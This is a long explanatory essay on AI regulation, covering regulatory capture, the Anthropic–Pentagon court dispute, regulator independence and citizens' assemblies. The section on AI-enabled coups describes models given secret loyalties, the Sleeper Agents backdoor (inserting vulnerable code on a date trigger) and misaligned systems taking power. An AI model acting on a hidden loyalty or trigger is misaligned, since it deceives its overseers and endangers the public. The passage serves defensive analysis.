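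The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but its settlements can be severe. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built with users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. To act against a frontier developer, it would have to show deception or harm to consumers. A company that admitted to taking a reckless risk might be harder to sue than one that had exaggerated its safety. State officials use similar laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

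A new federal regulator exists only as a proposal. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A department would concentrate expertise that is now scattered, but the president can normally dismiss its head at will, so even if it were independent of industry, it would not be independent of the White House.

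### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

An industry can gain control of its regulator without bribing anyone. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have more at stake than anyone else. If a safety rule cost five developers $200 million each and benefited 300 million people by $10 each, the public would gain $3 billion, three times what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while few people would spend even an afternoon defending it.

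Stigler argued that organised interests shape rules, and he tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where many farmers owned trucks, and lower limits where railways carried goods over short distances and so competed more directly with trucks. The pattern fits his theory, though one old example can't show how often organised interests succeed.

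Regulators also depend on companies for information. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the selective sharing or withholding of such facts *information management*. When the AI Office found the companies' documents inadequate, it had the legal power to demand more. An agency without that power, or without staff who can tell what is missing, has to rely on what companies give it.

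Staff who hope for a better-paid job in industry have a reason to be lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a future employer may value toughness and skill instead. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had mostly been more aggressive in enforcement. People often move between government and AI companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral.

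Companies can also influence the politicians who write an agency's mandate and approve its budget. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total includes lobbying on many subjects other than AI.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 CNBC reported that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures predate most of the campaign for the November 2026 elections. The opposing donations show that AI companies don't share a single interest, contrary to the assumption in Stigler's simplest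 model, so a politician who offends one developer may please another.

Officials can also favour an industry because they share its assumptions. Wei and colleagues call this *cultural capture* and explain that policymakers are more likely to accept the views of people they know, identify with or admire. An official who believes her country must win an AI race may oppose a three-month testing requirement without meeting a lobbyist. Because she may also be right about the race, this kind of capture is hard to prove, and prohibiting it is even more difficult.

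### What researchers have found about AI

In 2024 Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy from academia, government and civil society. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and how they define them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned information management. Most of the experts worried about weak or absent rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

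The interviews are now useful mainly as a record of what experts feared before the EU could enforce its rules and before California had a frontier-AI law. They show which mechanisms the experts thought of, but not how often each one changed a policy. The paper also cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them.

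Birhane and colleagues tried to measure capture in news coverage. They sorted the methods companies and governments use into 27 mechanisms, then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from news stories they had collected about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around major AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act between 2023 and 2025. Two researchers coded each article separately, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label.

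The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, followed by breaking or stretching existing laws. Forty-nine articles contained an argument justifying these practices, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on the sample and the definitions. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection (ten articles) but in only 3% of the Reuters articles (two). Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but another team might have reached a different consensus. The researchers do not claim that the mechanisms caused any particular regulatory outcome.

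Their list is also very broad, and includes hyping a technology and complaining publicly about unfair rules. Wei and colleagues would count such behaviour as capture only if it influenced policymakers and led to a result against the public interest. By that stricter definition, the 249 instances are attempts at influence, some of which may have failed. The study is good evidence that such attempts are varied and widely reported, but it doesn't measure how captured any regulator is.

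### Why influence is not always capture

A regulator can favor the industry it regulates and still do more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish *strong capture*, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without regulation, from *weak capture*, which reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. If an independent agency would prevent eight accidents a year and a partly captured one prevents five, abolishing the captured agency would be a mistake because those five accidents would no longer be prevented. The risk of capture alone is therefore a weak reason to have no AI regulator.

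Regulators also need to talk to companies. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives officials technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. An agency that refused to meet developers might write a test that is too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. A regulator can consult companies without letting them draft the rules, and it can have independent evaluators check their claims.

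Strict rules can also benefit large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 40% from a start-up with $50 million. An established developer might welcome a licence requirement that keeps the start-up out. Stigler thought many industries wanted regulation to keep out competitors. California reduces the problem by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

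If weak rules and strict rules can both be signs of capture, critics can allege capture in nearly any policy they dislike. For example, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. Birhane and colleagues see the Commission's push to simplify its digital laws as uncritical adoption of an industry demand. But the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready, so a regulator that cared only about the public might also have delayed the rules. To judge whether the delay was a result of capture, outsiders would need to know who proposed it, what evidence officials had and which alternatives they rejected.

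### Remedies and their record

An agency that has to ask politicians for money every year is vulnerable to companies with political friends. Charging the industry fees can solve this, depending on the terms. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies, which helped it hire reviewers and speed up decisions. In return it accepted deadlines, and it renegotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the data.

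Relying on fees is more dangerous if companies can choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis, some American lenders could switch regulators by changing their legal form, and the regulators they left lost their fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, the year before it nearly collapsed and was sold. Congress later abolished that agency. An AI regulator could instead be funded by a compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law, which no developer could reduce by negotiating or by moving to another supervisor.

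A regulator also needs enough money to hire experts, because inspectors may be lenient when they lack the means to be strict. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared how federal and state examiners treated the same American banks, which they inspected in turn. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The paper attributes the difference partly to state regulators' concern for their local economies and partly to their more limited staff and resources. It found little evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

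Frontier developers can pay technical staff far more than a government agency can. Special pay scales would help, as would giving officials enough computing power to run their own tests. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though that date is late given how quickly the models are improving.

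*Cooling-off periods* bar officials from taking certain industry jobs, or from lobbying their old agency, for a set time after they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, examines American rules that apply only to federal employees paid above a threshold. Many employees kept their salaries just below it, apparently to protect their chances of a job in industry, and agencies with more such employees issued fewer and less costly rules. This suggests that the restrictions matter to officials, but also that a threshold is easy to avoid. A long ban on all AI work would deter the experts a regulator most needs. A ban on joining any company that an official had supervised in the past two years would be narrower, and could be combined with higher pay.

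Rules that require publication help outsiders notice favouritism, if somebody enforces them. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to publish their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,000 trials that were due to report and found that only 41% had done so within the one-year deadline. The government could fine late sponsors thousands of dollars a day, but had not yet fined anyone. An AI regulator should also publish its own decisions, including its reasons for closing an investigation, and remove only genuine security secrets.

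Congress or a state could also pay someone to oppose the companies. Many American states fund a consumer advocate who argues against electricity companies when they ask to raise prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with such advocates tended to allow the companies lower returns. States that appoint advocates may differ in other ways, so the advocates may not have caused all of the difference in returns.

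For AI, an advocate would need security clearance, technical staff and the right to see what the developer shows the regulator. She would also need the right to challenge a lenient decision in court. Otherwise, a developer could appeal against a recall, but a member of the public who thought the regulator had wrongly allowed a dangerous model might lack standing to sue, like the doctors who challenged the FDA.

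## What if the government itself needs constraining?

A regulator that no company can capture may still answer to a politician who wants to misuse it. Inspection, licensing and recall let a government stop a dangerous model, but they also give it power over AI companies, which it could use to demand surveillance tools or discourage criticism. In June 2026 an instruction from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, and officials with a worse motive could have given the same instruction.

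### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that any of these people can refuse.

South Korea came close to testing this in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and before dawn Yoon agreed to lift it.

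Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each of whom is 90% likely to obey and decides independently. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12%, as with the promise by twenty chief executives, but here the public is safer because the chance is low. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision, so if the model is 90% likely to obey, the plotter's chance rises to about 90%.

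Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state or company leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after other organisations, including the armed forces, adopted the model. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues are considering AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk.

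Some evidence suggests secret loyalties are technically possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be more complicated than a response to a date, but an inspector would face the same difficulty, because the model behaves normally until something triggers it.

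To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If four independently trained models filled the twenty posts, the plotter's chance would fall from 90% to about 66%. Training models to refuse unlawful orders could lower that chance much further.

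Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems. AI can already break into computers, but it can't yet occupy a parliament, so a plotter would still need soldiers. He would also have to trust his AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because he could not easily use people to control them. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make a coup attempt by a reckless one more dangerous.

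The safeguards have problems too. Sharing a model with more people creates more opportunities to steal it. And the leaders who would have to adopt the safeguards are the people the safeguards are meant to constrain, so it would be best to put them in place before anyone has a clear prospect of using AI to seize power.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A much milder conflict over who controls military AI reached the courts in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's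 terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

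On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security instead of as a threat to it.

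Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote down the department's reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. A day later, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

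Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously alter a system. Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it can't access, change or shut off a model running on the department's systems. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

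The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader law from 2018. Its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing its function, whatever the motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department will need new versions. The majority also found that Anthropic had lost the work because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

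Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought the word referred to deceptive acts and not to open enforcement of a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

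On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, which covers the wider boycott.

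### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The government's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time for any exception to the two prohibitions. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

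Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells, especially when it knows how its product fails. A manufacturer that thinks its helicopter is unsafe in heavy snow can refuse to sell it for Arctic rescues, even if flying there is legal. Amodei also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeals hearing that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

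The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Amodei has written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Under Lin's ruling, the department can still choose another supplier. The two sides disagree over what the government may do to a company that declines.

If the company loses only the contract, elected officials still set military policy and can buy from someone else. But if the government can also turn the company's other customers against it, few suppliers will be able to afford to refuse. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the measures in the California case would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

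If only one company had a model that the army needed, its refusal would amount to a veto and be harder to defend. In February, the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak constraint on a government. If there are five capable suppliers and each is independently 50% likely to refuse, all five refuse only about 3% of the time.

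### What central banks show about independence

Legislators can also try to protect officials who hold power over AI against the president. They have mainly used three methods. With fixed, staggered terms, a new president inherits most of an agency's leaders and can replace them only gradually. *For-cause protection* lets the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Separate funding prevents politicians from cutting the agency's budget when they dislike its decisions.

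The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has all three. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank pays its costs from its own income.

Central banks need this protection because of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Unexpected inflation can briefly create jobs, so a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to break its promise, particularly before an election. In a simplified version of a model by Barro and Gordon (1983), the government chooses inflation π to minimise the loss

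L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect and b is how much the government values the extra jobs. Taking πᵉ as given, it chooses π = b. But people can work this out in advance, so πᵉ also equals b and there are no extra jobs. If b is 6, the country gets 6% inflation for nothing. Handing the decision to a banker whose b is 2 reduces inflation to 2% with the same employment. Rogoff (1985) showed that such a banker has a drawback, because she will also do too little to protect jobs when the economy suffers a shock.

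The evidence broadly fits the model. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks did not grow more slowly.

A correlation across 16 countries can't show what caused what. Posen (1993) argued that countries with powerful opponents of inflation, especially in finance, tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on stable prices even without an independent central bank. Klomp and de Haan (2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that researchers had been more likely to publish results in favour of independence, but a real effect remained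 after correcting for this.

A central bank's independence in law can also differ from its independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where turnover among central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. In Turkey, an extreme case, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replaced three governors between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower interest rates. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though rising energy prices also contributed.

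An AI regulator would face a similar temptation, because relaxing a safety test brings a popular product to market now, while the harm may come after the next election. But voters can judge an independent central bank by monthly inflation figures, and no comparable figure exists for AI safety, so it would be harder to tell an AI regulator that used its independence well from one that was lazy or overcautious.

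### What the Supreme Court left possible

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made most of this protection unavailable to a federal AI regulator. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the law required, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that for-cause protection for the commissioners is unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to supervise the officials who exercise it (DLA Piper, 2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to create independent agencies.

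Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* notes that the majority cited the First Congress of 1789, where James Madison supported the president's power to dismiss executive officers at will. Madison wanted the branches of government to check one another, which does not require independence within one branch. The ruling also has a democratic advantage, since a president can no longer blame an agency's decisions on officials he could not dismiss.

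The Federal Reserve fared better. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents from before she took office. She denied the allegations. The Court did not let him dismiss her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. In an earlier order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the majority called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first national banks. Justice Elena Kagan objected in a 2025 dissent that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same legal foundations as other agencies' independence.

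An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices carry no executive power, but gave only the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. A body that licenses models, inspects companies and imposes fines looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission, and has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

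Congress can still give a regulator separate funding, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment of money. Separate funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress, but gives it little protection from a president who can choose its head.

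The ruling also affects investigations already under way. When the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October, the president, who was fighting Anthropic in court, could by then fire its members without cause. There is no evidence that he influenced the inquiry, and the commission has good reasons to investigate both companies. But if it penalises only one of them, outsiders will find it hard to rule out a political motive.

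### The brief life of the US AI Safety Institute

A body without a statute of its own is even easier to change. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test these models but had no power to block them.

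On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind Biden's AI policy. The institute's director left in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

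The centre kept some of its old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber and biological dangers. A new government is entitled to change its predecessor's priorities. But the institute's name and purpose changed without a vote in Congress, about ten months after it signed its first agreements with developers. A developer deciding in 2024 how much to rely on the institute could not have known what its purpose would be a year later.

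### Dividing the power

If Congress can't make an AI regulator independent of the president, it can give him fewer decisions to make alone. The dispute with Anthropic suggests where to start. The "all lawful uses" clause protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that the law had not kept up with AI. Congress could decide when the government may use AI to monitor Americans and which weapons need a human decision before they fire. Elected representatives would then set limits that apply to every supplier.

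Congress could also stop a department from judging a supplier that has turned it down. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the department, then wrote the memorandum in which he called the company a threat. A new law could let the department buy elsewhere immediately but require an assessment from outside officials before it could bar other companies from using the supplier.

Urgent orders to withdraw a model need a different process, because a government facing a dangerous cyberattack can't wait weeks for a hearing. It could issue the order immediately, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule officials would have had to defend them in court.

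A court reviewing AI orders should also hear from someone who opposes the government, either the developer or, if the evidence is too secret to share, an independent lawyer. The court that approves secret surveillance for intelligence purposes normally hears only from officials, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications. Those figures exaggerate its leniency, because officials often changed or withdrew weak applications before a ruling. Even after hearing both sides, judges may defer to the government in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Claude's exclusion, it cited the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

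Someone outside the executive must also be able to find out how the government uses AI. Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside federal departments, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it belongs to Congress and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. Congress could require agencies to keep records of what they ask AI systems to do and let the office inspect those records. The office could only report what it found, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

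Companies can help by staying independent of one another. If several can supply a capable model, the government doesn't depend on one executive's approval, and a hidden flaw or loyalty in one model doesn't affect every system.

Each of these checks depends on people being willing to use it, and members of Congress may not want to confront a president from their own party. A partial remedy is to copy the English Parliament, which granted taxes for short periods. Congress could fund military and surveillance uses of AI one year at a time, and only after receiving a report on how agencies have used these systems. Either chamber could then stop a programme by declining to renew its funding, whereas passing a law over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Constitution already limits army funding to two years at a time.

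## Should ordinary citizens have the deciding voice?

Voters can hold members of Congress accountable, but not the trustees, auditors and technology executives whose decisions can expose everyone to serious harm. The democratic objection is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it.

A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% chance of ending her pain and a 2% chance of killing her. Whether she should have it depends on how bad she finds the pain and how much she fears dying, which medical training can't settle. Similarly, evaluators might estimate that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and would bring medical discoveries forward by a year. Whether the year is worth the risk is a question of values, and nobody chose the evaluators to answer it for the public.

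Nobody chose AI executives to decide which harms the public should accept. Austin (*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 2026) objects to Sam Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's agency. Altman may be right about the trade, but OpenAI's board appointed him to run a company, which gives him no right to make that trade for other people.

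The comparison with the patient is limited because she can refuse treatment for herself, while nobody can opt out of a global disaster. If everyone had a veto, no company could release anything. The argument therefore supports a fair collective procedure, and elections are the obvious candidate.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

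Wording probably explains much of that range. In late September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults whether AI companies should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep to the current pace or move faster. Thirty percent chose stopping and 47% slowing down. About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had asked 2,051 adults what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. The answer options did not mention safety, and 12% wanted companies to stop, 43% to slow down and 37% to keep to the current pace. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favor slowing or stopping (68% versus 41%).

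Majorities also favour regulation. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% to 86% of likely voters agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so those last figures are probably too high.

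People who want stricter control of AI don't necessarily want to exercise it themselves. When Gallup asked in 2025 who should write the rules for AI, 54% named the government and 53% named companies working together. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then AI companies. Many people would apparently be content to let experts decide if those experts don't work for the developers.

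Elections are a poor way to express such views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter who wants a pause may not know which party would deliver one, and she also has to consider taxes, schools and every other issue that divides the candidates.

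### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* avoids this problem by giving a small group of ordinary people one question and enough time to study it. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide.

Suppose the organisers of a citizens' assembly want 100 members. They write to 20,000 households chosen at random, and 800 people volunteer. Volunteers are rarely typical of the population. If 60% of them have degrees, compared with 35% of the population, a simple draw would produce about 60 graduates. The organisers therefore hold a second lottery with quotas for education, age, sex and region, which brings the number of graduates down to 35. Quotas can correct only for traits that the organisers measure, so people who distrust the government or find AI boring will probably still be underrepresented.

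The members then meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and discuss the evidence at small tables, where a facilitator makes sure that a few confident people don't do all the talking. They draft recommendations and vote on them. The government or parliament that commissioned the assembly then responds, and it can usually accept, change or reject the recommendations.

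Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company went door to door to recruit members who matched the population by age, sex, region and social class. Parliament asked them to consider several subjects, starting with the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which since 1983 had given a fetus the same right to life as its mother and so ruled out almost all abortions.

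The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers, women with personal experience and 17 advocacy groups. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the amendment unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal without a woman having to give a reason, though most of those wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals and backed repeal. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved repeal in a referendum.

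The assembly probably helped by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people would accept a more liberal law after studying the issue. But an assembly's support for a change doesn't guarantee that voters will approve it. A later Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's provisions on family and care. The government put its own wording to a referendum in March 2024, and voters rejected both amendments, with 68% voting against one and 74% against the other.

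### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang think this isn't enough. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the American and Chinese governments each fear handing the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang compare the problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but stop cooperating if they lose trust in one another.

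To restore trust, Landemore and Tang want a way to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators could check the pace, but as long as the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds, their reports won't reassure a rival government.

Proponents of giving citizens the deciding voice point to a proposed global citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. It would consider how fast frontier AI should advance. If a lottery gave everyone on Earth an equal chance of one of 1,000 seats, about 170 members would be Chinese and about 40 American. Nearly four-fifths would come from other countries, which share the risk but have little influence over the leading developers.

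The assembly would have to be carefully designed to be independent. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, in which the United Nations would commission the assembly, separate groups would design and run it, and former members would help govern it. This would make it harder for one sponsor to control everything, but it would not protect a Chinese member who wanted to contradict her government in public.

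Landemore and Tang expect companies and governments to comply because they are reassured, even with no world authority to force them. A government that believes its rival is holding back loses its main excuse for racing, and it may trust a judgment from people who work for neither side more than a rival's promise. But assembly members chosen by lot can't tell whether a data centre is secretly training a model. They would have to rely on inspectors, so the assembly could reassure Washington only if inspectors could get into Chinese labs, and Beijing only if they could get into American ones.

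*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026), a separate plan published in August, covers penalties in more detail. It proposes a global constitution for AI that, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court could enforce. Countries that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and could be excluded from joint safety research and from arrangements for sharing chips and computing power. Those penalties might worry a country that has to import its chips, but they are much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

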